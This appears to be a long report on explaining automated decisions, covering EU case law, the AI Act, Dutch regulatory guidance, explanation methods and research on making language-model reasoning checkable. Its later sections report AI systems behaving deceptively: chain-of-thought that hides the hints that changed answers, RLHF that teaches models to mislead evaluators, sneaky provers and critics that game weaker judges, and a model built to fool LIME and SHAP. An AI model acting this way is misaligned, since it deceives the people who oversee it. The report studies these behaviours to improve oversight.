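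However, the Court ruled out only the "mere" communication of a formula, so a company can still attach one to its explanation. With the formula and CK's own values, a consumer group or a lawyer working with a statistician could have recalculated her score and discovered that it did not match the refusal. A short explanation in plain words is easier to read but does not let anyone do this. The Court did not adopt the expert's list or require every explanation to let the reader verify the calculation. CK can check her data under another part of Article 15, but she largely has to trust the company's account of how it used them.

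The Court was stricter about the contradiction in CK's own case. If the Vienna court confirms there were two results, Dun & Bradstreet must give her the credit profile the operator received and explain why it differed from the score she was sent.

The Court also suggested that, for credit profiling of this kind, it may be enough to tell the person how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but it is only a hint, because the Court left the decision to the judges in Vienna. It is also ambiguous. A company could read it as a request for one tipping point, such as "with one fewer unpaid bill, we would have accepted you", or for a description of how the result responds to each fact it used. The second reading would help CK more, because she could see whether a factor she considers unfair had made a difference.

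PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) describes a Finnish case in which a man asked why a system had automatically rejected his loan application. He learned that he would have received the loan if he had been a woman, or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. These two counterfactuals gave him a strong argument that the decision was discriminatory, although counterfactuals often help people more with their next application than with a complaint about the last one. A lender that chooses its own counterfactuals would have good reason to pick different ones.

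### Trade secrets and bought-in scores

A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's data, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. That body weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that a member state cannot fix the outcome in advance.

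The Wisconsin judges in Loomis's case ruled without seeing how COMPAS calculated its scores, but a European company has to show its secret formula to somebody. This partly solves the problem of false explanations, because an authority can run the formula on CK's data and compare the result with what the company told her. CK cannot do this herself, so she depends on the authority to do it and to have staff who can read a scoring model.

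The Court gave only general guidance on how to weigh the interests. A judge may order full or partial disclosure if it goes no further than necessary to protect a person's right to an effective legal remedy. Secrecy should not result in a refusal to provide any information at all. One authority might therefore let CK see the weight of every factor, while another might disclose only the names of the most important ones.

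In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21, December 2023), the Court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract (Arthur Cox, *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*). An agency therefore cannot avoid the rules on automated decisions by arguing that it only supplies the score and its client decides.

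### Duties to the affected person and to the decision-maker

The GDPR gave CK, as the affected person, rights against the company. Other European rules are meant to help the person who decides whether to follow an AI recommendation, and they require different information.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, contains both kinds. Article 86 is for affected people. If an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk AI system's output, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk systems include many of those used in employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right, so it matters mainly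 for decisions that a human makes with AI advice. If a benefits officer reads a risk score and then genuinely makes up her own mind, her decision may fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but the claimant could still use Article 86.

Articles 13 and 14 protect the quality of the officer's judgment. Article 13 requires the supplier of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough that the organisations using it can interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its abilities and limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override its output. Neither article entitles the claimant to any information.

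Article 18 of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive also gives rights to the affected person. Where a lender's creditworthiness check involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks, give her own view and request a review. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 18 applies even if a computer did not make the decision alone. CK would probably not have benefited, because the directive does not generally treat a continuing service paid for in instalments as credit. According to an opinion in the Dutch government's official publications, the Officiële Bekendmakingen, a proposed Dutch article with similar rights could cause confusion, because its wording differs slightly from the GDPR's and, after SCHUFA, both would apply to the same credit checks.

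The EU changed the AI Act's timetable in July 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations as reasons for amending the Act. The new dates come from the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

| Rule | Who receives the information | Date of application |
|---|---|---|
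| GDPR, Article 15 | Affected person, on request | May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Affected person, on request | Apparently 2 August 2026 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Consumer, on request | 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Organisations that use a high-risk system, and the people who oversee it | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products that EU safety laws already cover |

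Article 86 seems to have started to apply with most of the Act on 2 August 2026, because it is in Chapter IX and the Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 13 and 14. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. A bank could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until December 2027. A rejected customer could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses, which already exists. A court may have to decide who is right.

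If the customer is right, there will be sixteen months in which organisations must explain what role a system played in their decisions, but the system's suppliers do not yet have to give them the information in Article 13. The Omnibus also weakened a duty to train staff. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, organisations no longer have to ensure that employees who work with AI understand it well enough, only to support them in developing that understanding.

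California has connected the two kinds of duty. Under regulations that the state's privacy agency finalised in 2025, consumers can ask about the logic of automated technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in significant decisions, such as those about loans or jobs. Technology falls outside this definition only if a human reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The regulations gave businesses until 1 January 2027 to comply. British regulators have taken a similar approach in draft guidance. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* reports that, under the draft, a reviewer must have the training to understand a system's logic, limitations and risks, and must step in before the decision takes effect, and that occasional spot checks are not enough.

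These rules make it harder for a company to escape its duties by paying someone to click "approve". They also raise the question of how to prove that a reviewer understands the output. A company would learn more by testing reviewers with some outputs it knows to be wrong than by asking them whether they feel able to interpret the output. Kalff and Simbeck's experiment with human resources managers suggests that people can feel able to interpret an output even when they misread it.

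### The Dutch draft guidance

On 21 April 2026, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), published draft guidance on how to meet the European duties. It took comments until 26 May. According to the notice for a May workshop, CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, the guidance would come out later in the year. The AP appears not to have published a final version by early October.

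The AP says organisations should always offer a general explanation, usually before the decision, of the kinds of data they use and how much weight each factor has. On request, they must also give a personal explanation, normally within a month. It has to include the data used as factors in that decision, the essential parts of the algorithm (such as weights and intermediate scores), and how the data relate to the result.

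Including weights and intermediate scores could easily make an explanation as unreadable as the ones the Court of Justice rejected. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) describes the AP's solution of providing the information in layers. The first layer shows the person what the decision is, which data mattered most, and what rights she has. She can click through to the details, so an adviser can check them without every customer having to read them.

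The AP also wants clear wording. It cites a ruling by an Amsterdam court and advises against "may", "could" and "possibly", because a person who reads that her income "may have played a role" does not know whether it did. It gives "You scored high on FEAT_1_V.0.1" as an example of a bad explanation for refusing a loan. It prefers to tell the applicant that the lender rejected the application and that the amount requested had the greatest impact. That is a clear improvement, but on its own it would hardly satisfy the Court of Justice, because the applicant does not learn which other data the lender used or whether a smaller loan would have been approved.

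The most far-reaching part of the draft concerns the choice of model. The AP places models on a range from easy to explain to opaque. The easy ones include small decision trees, short lists of rules and, in the AP's example, a formula that prices a house at €100,000 plus €5,000 per square metre. Organisations can make larger models, in the middle of the range, partly transparent with feature attributions or counterfactuals. The AP knows of no technique that explains the decisions of opaque models, such as large neural networks, well enough. It expects organisations to find out whether they can explain a model's decisions before they start using it. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance addressing the right to explanation* (2026) concludes that organisations with opaque models are unlikely to meet their duties.

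This would rule out letting a large language model reject loan or job applications on its own. The AP does not accept asking the model for its reasons as a solution. If a model says the square root of 9 is 3 and explains that 3 times 3 is 9, it has given a good argument for the answer, but it has not described how it produced that answer. Similarly, a language model that rejects a job application could write a sensible paragraph about missing experience even if something else in the application had led to the rejection.

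An organisation could still use a language model for part of the work. Suppose the model reads an applicant's payslips and records her income, and a short points score then determines whether she gets the loan. The lender would have to tell her about both steps, because the model might have misread a payslip. It can show her the recorded income and the exact calculation that followed. She could then catch a misreading by comparing the recorded income with her payslips, without needing to understand the model.

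The AP's view is a draft from one country's regulator, and the courts may disagree with it. It is also stricter about counterfactuals than the Court of Justice, which thought they might be enough for credit profiling, while the AP thinks organisations may have to add more information. The stricter view seems right for language models. A credit score depends on a fixed set of facts, so a company can test what happens when one of them changes, but free text has no such set. Small differences in wording can also change a language model's output, as they did in the Oxford trial of chatbots. A company might truthfully tell an applicant that a different adjective would have got her the job, but this counterfactual would not give her a principle that anyone could defend or dispute.

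Many organisations have yet to choose what kind of explanation to give. Metro's *Privacywaakhond waarschuwt* (2026) reports that the AP, the data protection authority, examined 29 Dutch debt collectors and found that some made decisions entirely automatically, often without knowing which rules applied. Some used AI to search the internet, including social media, for information about debtors and then estimated the chance of collecting the money. The AP wants them to keep a human involved in decisions with major consequences and explain clearly to debtors how they use algorithms. The industry association says it fully agrees but cannot tell whether its members work this way. Hart van Nederland's *Privacywaakhond legt Uber boete van 825 miljoen euro op* reports that the AP also fined Uber €825 million for automatically closing drivers' accounts between 2020 and 2022 without informing them.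 Uber is appealing.

People also have to know they can ask. In an AP survey of 1,480 Dutch residents, nearly two in five did not know they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions about them.

### Whether current methods are good enough

A company must explain the procedure it "actually applied", so its explanation has to be faithful as well as clear. It also has to help the person contest the decision. A short points score can meet all three requirements, since the company can describe the calculation. Companies with black-box models depend on post-hoc methods, and legal scholars and computer scientists question whether these methods can meet them.

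In *How should AI decisions be explained?* (2024), Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and colleagues compared explanation methods with the requirements of several areas of European and German law. They found that each area requires different properties, and that current methods do not fully provide them. The biggest gaps were in correctness and in estimates of how certain an explanation is. The AP cites an interdisciplinary study that similarly found that no available method explained decisions completely enough for the affected person to check them.

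One problem is that a feature attribution can be correct about the model and still mislead the reader about what matters. Suppose that a lender wants to know how much applicants have saved, because savings predict repayment. It sees only the balance of each applicant's account, which also contains the money for next month's rent. The lender's model therefore calculates

score = account balance − rent due

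The average applicant has €2,800 in the account and owes €800 in rent, so her score is 2,000. Another applicant has €3,000 and owes €1,000, which also gives 2,000. Compared with the average, her attribution is +200 for the balance and −200 for the rent. In this example, rent has no connection with repayment, and the model subtracts it only to work out her savings. But she will probably conclude from the −200 that the lender considers people with high rents a bad risk. If she moved to a flat that cost €500, she would keep €500 less in the account for rent, and her score would stay the same unless she saved the difference.

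Rick Wilming and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) that many popular methods assign importance to an input of this kind even when it has no statistical connection with the outcome. The Court of Justice wants companies to explain the principle behind the model, which in this case is that savings count, but the attribution does not contain that principle. A lender that understands its own model can add it in a sentence. If a model has hundreds of inputs, the lender may not know which of them work like the rent.

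A second problem is that the company chooses the explanation. Sebastian Bordt and colleagues in Tübingen argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that the two sides usually have opposing interests when the law requires an explanation. Post-hoc methods involve many choices without a single right answer, so a company can pick the explanation that suits it. With the original loan formula, for example, the choice of baseline determined whether the refused applicant's years in her job counted for or against her. A lender that wanted to discourage complaints about its treatment of people who change jobs could report the figure that counted in her favour.

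Companies can also manipulate these explanations, as *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), by Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues, showed. Like SHAP, LIME explains a decision by feeding a model altered versions of a person's record and observing how the output changes. Many of these altered records don't resemble any real person's. The researchers built a model that recognised them and judged them without using race, while it judged real defendants from the COMPAS data by race. The explanations often ranked a harmless, irrelevant factor as most important, rather than race.

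This kind of fraud takes effort and would be risky, because an authority that obtained the model could test it on real records. Choosing a convenient baseline is easier and may not break any rule. Regulators could prevent this by prescribing the baseline for each kind of decision, for instance by requiring a comparison with people who only just passed.

Counterfactuals avoid some of these difficulties. If a company runs its real model on a changed record and reports the result, the statement is true of the procedure it applied. But the company still decides which changes to report, and some critics say that counterfactuals make people dependent on whoever supplies them. To reduce the company's influence over the choice, a regulator could require it to report the effect of changing each fact it used, one at a time.

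The Court's standard for credit scores is demanding, but lenders can meet it. They can use a simple model, often with little loss of accuracy on data in tables, or combine counterfactuals with a full list of the data and a plain account of the main factors. They may also need to let a regulator test whether the explanation matches the model. No combination of current methods seems to meet the standard for a language model that decides alone on free text.

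### Two refusal notices

A hypothetical credit agency scores people who apply for phone contracts. Everyone starts with 50 points, gains 2 for each full year at their current address, and loses 15 for each unpaid bill that a creditor has sent to debt collection. The phone operator accepts applicants with 50 points or more. It refuses an applicant who has lived at her address for four years and has one bill in debt collection, because her score is 50 + 8 − 15 = 43.

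This notice, which resembles what CK received, would fail the Court's test:

> We cannot offer you a contract because your credit standing may be insufficient. Our partner calculated your score using a recognised statistical method that gave equal weight to various socio-demographic data. The method is a trade secret, so we cannot provide further details.

The applicant does not learn her score, which data the agency used, or what would have changed the result. The notice also cites trade secrecy as a reason to give her nothing further. Adding the agency's formula in mathematical notation would not by itself make the notice acceptable.

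The following version should pass:

> We have refused your application for a contract at €10 a month. A computer made this decision, and no employee has reviewed it. We based the decision on your credit score, which is 43. We accept customers with 50 or more. The credit agency used two facts about you. You have lived at your address for four years, which added 8 points to a starting score of 50. An electricity company sent an unpaid bill of €62 to debt collection in March, which took away 15 points. Without the unpaid bill, your score would have been 58 and we would have accepted you. We would also have accepted you with the bill if you had lived at your address for eight years. If either fact is wrong, or if you think we should decide differently, you can reply to this letter. An employee who can change the decision will read your reply. You can also complain to the data protection authority.

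The applicant can see at once whether she recognises the bill. If both facts are correct, she can still argue that time at an address is a poor measure of reliability for someone who recently moved for work. The notice gives her enough information to ask for a justification of the rule, though it does not contain one. She would need the authority's help to confirm that the agency used only those two facts.

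A real score may use dozens of facts, and a notice describing them all would be too long. The company could list every fact in a second layer and name on the first page any fact that would have reversed the refusal if it alone had been different. Sometimes no single change would have been enough, because the applicant has several problems. The notice should then give the smallest combination of changes that would have been enough. Otherwise, she may fix one problem, apply again, and be refused again.

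## Training language models to give reasons a non-expert can check

A person can't follow a language model's calculations, but the model can write an explanation in ordinary words. The reader can also ask the model about any part she doesn't understand, which she can't do with a list of feature attributions.

A model's explanation is itself an output of the model, and its reasons may not be the ones that led to the answer. A reader may therefore want to know whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it gives the model's actual reasons, and whether she can use it to check the answer. Legibility is how easily a less capable reader can check the reasoning offered for an answer. An explanation can be legible without being faithful. For example, a clear proof that a sum is correct lets anyone verify the sum, even if the model found the answer in some other way.

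### Whether the stated reasons produced the answer

Reasoning models are language models that write out their steps, called a chain of thought, before they give a final answer. To test whether those steps leave something out, researchers can plant a hint. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question. The researchers ask again, but add that an expert thinks the answer is C. If the model now answers C, the hint probably changed its answer, and a faithful chain of thought would mention the hint.

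In 2025, researchers at Anthropic ran this test with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint had changed the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so readers cannot assume that a more thorough explanation is more faithful. Models rewarded in training for using the hints came to rely on them but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

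Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on a model's developer and training than on its size. Some models are therefore far more faithful in this respect than those in the 2025 test. But the rates also depend on what counts as a mention, and three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

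Models mentioned the hint in only 53.9% of cases when it encouraged them to agree with a suggested answer. This matters to anyone who tells a chatbot what answer they hope for. If a patient says her family has played down her symptoms, ChatGPT Health may give her less urgent advice without mentioning her family in its reasons.

A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only about 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint. Young concludes that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in what they tell the user. But the final answers may just summarise the reasoning and leave much of it out.

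Planted hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning in ordinary questions. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to contradictory questions, with different reasons each time. For instance, it might answer yes both when asked whether the Rhine is longer than the Elbe and when asked whether the Elbe is longer than the Rhine. Reasoning models were generally more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful.

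Some researchers argue that chains of thought are useful for monitoring even if they are not perfectly faithful. A specialist who reviews thousands of them can discover that a model has a problem even if only some of them show signs of it. But a patient has only the explanation of her own case, and can't tell whether it is faithful.

For some tasks, developers can guarantee faithfulness by having the model translate the question into a short computer program, which a computer then runs to get the answer. Anyone who can read the program can see the calculation that produced the result. This works for arithmetic and logic, but nobody can write most medical or legal advice as a short program.

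### Longer explanations and readers' confidence

An explanation can affect readers who cannot check it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people questions that GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o had answered, along with the model's explanation, and asked them to estimate how likely each answer was to be correct. Most participants had no expertise in the subjects, so they had to judge mainly from the text.

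The researchers also recorded each model's internal confidence (the probability it assigned to its own answer), which chatbots do not normally display. They then paired right answers with wrong ones and calculated how often the right answer had the higher confidence. Guessing would give 50%. The figure was 75% to 78% for the models' internal confidence, but only about 59% or 60% for the readers' confidence. The models therefore had useful information about which answers were doubtful that their explanations did not convey.

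In a further experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. With GPT-3.5, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The shortest, at about nine words, gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. Longer explanations made readers more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. When a right answer was paired with a wrong one, readers were more confident in the right one in 54% of pairs with long explanations and 57% with the shortest, a difference too small to mean much.

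A possible remedy is to match the wording to the model's internal confidence, so that a doubtful answer begins with "I am not sure". The researchers simulated this by keeping only the judgments in which the wording already matched. Readers' confidence was then closer to the models' real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But readers' own answers did not become more accurate. When participants in the multiple-choice experiments rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right 39% of the time. A warning is therefore most useful to someone who can take the question to a doctor or a lawyer.

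The remedy also needs a model whose confidence is reasonably accurate. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models are still overconfident on average, and more so on hard tasks, where readers most need a warning.

### Training a model against a weaker checker

Developers can try to make errors easier to find instead of warning readers about doubtful answers. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a method developed at OpenAI. A strong model, the prover, writes solutions to school maths problems. A much weaker model, the verifier, reads each solution and scores how likely it is to be correct. The verifier, trained with roughly a thousand times less computing power, stands in for a human reader who is less capable than the system.

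In the ideal outcome, the prover solves every problem correctly and the verifier accepts all of its solutions, a property called completeness. The verifier also rejects every wrong solution that a prover of the same kind could write, which is called soundness. Real models reach neither ideal, so the researchers looked for improvement over several rounds of training. Each round has four steps:

1. The prover writes many solutions to each problem, some of them wrong.
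2. The verifier learns to score the correct solutions above the wrong ones, using the known answers.
3. The prover practises two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.
4. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training material and begin the next round with fresh copies of both models.

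The reward that worked best depends on how far a solution's score is above or below the average for that problem. Suppose that the prover writes four solutions:

| Solution | Verifier's score, relative to average | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | +3 | +3 | −3 |
| B, wrong | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| C, correct | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| D, wrong | −3 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, the prover is rewarded only for solution A. Solution C is also correct, but it gets no more reward than a wrong solution because the verifier, a weaker model, gives it a low score. The prover therefore learns to avoid correct methods that the verifier cannot follow.

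OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives an example of how the sneaky solutions change between rounds. In the problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. A sneaky solution from the first round gave 5 × 9 as 36, which anyone who knows the times tables can spot. A sneaky solution from the third round multiplied correctly but made Shawna five times as old as Aliya, which gave 75 for her father. A reader has to go back to the question to catch this error.

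To test whether the training helped people, Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 paid readers 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct. They balanced right and wrong solutions, excluded four readers who did no better than chance, and collected 15,983 judgments. For comparison, they also trained a prover only to get correct answers. This prover began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions later became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. Readers made nearly twice as many errors on its solutions as on less optimised ones.

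Over successive rounds of prover-verifier training, readers became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as those the model had written before the training, and the model solved substantially more problems. Readers also seemed to miss more of the errors in sneaky solutions as training went on, but this result is less certain. It comes from a pilot with 10 people who saw the rounds in order over a month, and the researchers consider it potentially flawed.

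The readers could presumably do school arithmetic but lacked time, so they were more like a busy judge with a rule list than a patient who knows no medicine. Experiments with different verifiers suggest that this difference matters. When the verifier was ten thousand times smaller than the prover, training became unstable and the solutions were poor. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that verification may be impossible if the checker's ability is too limited. Similarly, a layperson may be unable to check some medical arguments, however clearly a model writes them.

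### The legibility tax

OpenAI reports that training a model to write solutions people could check improved its accuracy only half as much as training it for correct answers alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the resulting accuracy at 60%, compared with 80% for the prover trained only for correctness. This loss of accuracy is called the legibility tax. A court might similarly lose accuracy by choosing a simple risk score, but here the model stays just as complex and only its writing changes.

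Whether checkable reasons are worth the lost accuracy depends on how many errors readers catch. Suppose 100 people each bring one problem. If they accept every answer from the more accurate model, 20 of them end up with a wrong answer. The checkable model gives 40 wrong answers, so its users would have to catch more than half of these to accept fewer wrong answers. Those who caught an error would still have no correct answer. The lost accuracy is therefore easiest to justify where acting on a wrong answer does much more harm than having no answer.

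Kim and Lee tried to make solutions checkable without losing accuracy by dividing the work between two models. A solver learns only to get the right answer. A translator then rewrites the solution so that a verifier can check it, and training penalises the translator if it changes the answer. On a test of school maths problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time. An ordinary prover they trained for comparison was right only 22.3% of the time.

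The result shows that using two models can avoid the loss of accuracy on easy maths, at least when the checker is another model. Kim and Lee used small, older models and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They also note that their ordinary prover had to write its proof without reasoning first, which may have caused part of its poor result. If so, letting a model work out the problem before writing for the reader might recover some of the accuracy without a separate translator.

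A translation is a post-hoc explanation. Kim and Lee call their translator faithful, meaning only that it keeps the solver's answer. This limitation hardly matters in maths, because a reader can check each line without knowing how the solver worked. But it would matter to a refused loan applicant who wants to know whether her postcode affected the solver's answer.

Kirchner and colleagues had already suggested a translator, partly to protect the chain of thought. They warn that if training rewards a model for how its chain of thought looks, that text may come to hide what the model is doing. Translating the chain of thought for the user, instead of training it to look good, would at least preserve a record for specialists to examine.

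### Debate before a judge who knows less

In debate, a second strong model looks for errors in the first model's argument. The two models argue for opposite answers, and a human or a weaker model decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who proposed the method in 2018, hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one convincingly, which would give the model with the correct answer an advantage.

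Researchers usually compare debate with a single adviser that argues for the right answer half the time and for the wrong one otherwise. Akbir Khan and colleagues did this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about a story that the debaters could read and quote from but the judges could not read. Debates helped both human judges and weaker models find the right answer, and training the debaters to be more persuasive helped further. With a single adviser, greater persuasive ability made judges less accurate because, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes, they agreed more often with stronger advisers.

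Part of the benefit came from the quotations, which gave judges evidence they would not otherwise have seen. Another 2024 study, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, used weaker language models as judges and included maths, coding and logic problems that the judges could read in full. On those problems, debate did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone. An argument about a line of code helps only a judge who can follow it, which is harder than understanding a quotation from a story.

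Later studies used questions closer to those lay people face. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 from the models' arguments, without access to the scientific articles behind them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology. About half began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sides of each debate, in three turns of up to 100 words.

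| What participants read | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |

Debate improved people's judgments on average, and the improvement was statistically significant. But the debate group happened to start ten points lower, so chance may explain part of its gain, and the groups ended only nine points apart. People who had read a debate were still unreliable judges. They chose the wrong statement more than 40% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

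Combining several people's verdicts helped more. Carro and colleagues found that majority votes among people who had read a debate were right 62.5% of the time, up from 43.1% before the debate. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further. A court or hospital could ask several people to vote on a difficult recommendation, but a patient using a chatbot alone could not.

Language models were less consistent judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, but lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. This is a problem for developers who want to use debate in training, because training requires far more verdicts than people could provide.

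*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) partly explains when debate helps a judge. It tests a form of debate in which one model proposes a solution to a coding or logic problem and a second, the critic, agrees or disagrees with it. In three of five pairings of models, this helped the judge, mostly by making it accept fewer wrong solutions. In these pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising errors, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of testing it. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

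Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique gave nearly all the benefit of a debate. The useful critiques were specific. For example, a critic might name an input for which a program gives the wrong result, and the judge could then try it. A chatbot could show its advice with one independent objection that the user can check, such as a symptom the advice doesn't explain. This would be cheaper to produce and quicker to read than a debate, though the study tested only AI judges.

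### When training rewards persuasion

Companies commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate or compare answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they prefer. If the raters cannot tell which answers are right, training also rewards answers that are wrong but convincing.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues tested models on programming tasks and questions with known answers. They found that training on an imperfect measure of quality taught a model to exploit its evaluators' weaknesses and persuade them even when it was wrong. When they rewarded only correct answers, the model gave more of them, but evaluators' approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, this model's explanations were generally unconvincing, and many evaluators answered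 that they were unsure.

Rewarding correctness can therefore produce right answers that people don't recognise as right, and rewarding approval can produce convincing errors. This is a serious objection to judging explanations by whether users like them. The human resources managers in Kalff and Simbeck's experiment rated dashboards with explanations more highly, although they mostly understood them no better. Training a model on such ratings would reward explanations for being liked, even when they didn't improve understanding. Rewarding a model for how much people rely on its advice would create a similar problem.

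Prover-verifier training deliberately produces convincing errors so that the verifier can learn to catch them. When a sneaky solution fools the verifier, the verifier is trained on it, and the same trick works less well in the next round. This defence depends on knowing the right answers, and many decisions in courts and public offices have no known right answer. Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, and in the same flawed pilot they found no significant improvement in how accurately people judged its solutions. Human readers also don't get the verifier's repeated practice. Another risk is that anyone who obtained the sneaky prover would have a model trained to write errors that are hard to spot.

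Debate relies on an opponent that gains by exposing errors. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models did not become better at misleading the judge in a debate, as one would expect if their opponents improved too. More capable judges did better. This is encouraging for developers who can choose a better judge, but when the judge is a patient, their medical knowledge stays the same as the models improve.

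The best evidence that debate can prevent convincing errors during training comes from Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini model on hard maths problems with a weaker Gemini model as the judge, and used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. When the judge received only the solution, the model soon learned to get wrong answers approved, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. When the judge also received a critique, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer.

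Training with a critic raised peak accuracy only slightly, from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy lasted as training continued, because developers who lack correct answers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training at that point.

The critic can also learn to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote much longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long texts. The researchers think this will probably happen by default, and report that critics in another group's similar experiment misled the judge with spurious objections. In their own experiment, they limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which kept the contest balanced but left less room for careful explanation. Steyvers and colleagues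 found that long texts also convince people more easily, so a limit might protect them too, though a short objection can still be wrong.

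## A child-welfare score and the experts who interpret it

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, staff on a child-protection hotline decide whether to send someone to investigate a family. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) guides them by rating the family's risk from 1 to 20, but it doesn't give reasons for the score. The county has published far more about the tool than Northpointe did about COMPAS, but staff have mostly had to guess why a family received a particular score. Families who want to know whether the tool is fair depend on researchers, who disagree with one another.

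### How the tool works

The county invited proposals for a predictive model in 2014 and chose a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology in New Zealand. Staff began using the tool in August 2016. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' undated web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes it as the first of its kind in child welfare and still in use.

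The developers analysed nearly 77,000 reports about children from 2010 to 2014, using about 800 facts from county records, which include earlier contact with child protection, jail, the courts, behavioural health and homelessness services. The first version predicted whether somebody would report the child again and whether a court would remove the child from home. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) explains in a review of research on such tools that it dropped the prediction about further reports because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. The tool now estimates only the chance that a judge will order the child's removal within two years.

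The program ranks children by estimated risk, divides the ranking into twenty equal groups scored 1 to 20, and shows the screener the highest score of any child in the report (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020). If three siblings score 6, 9 and 17, the screener sees 17.

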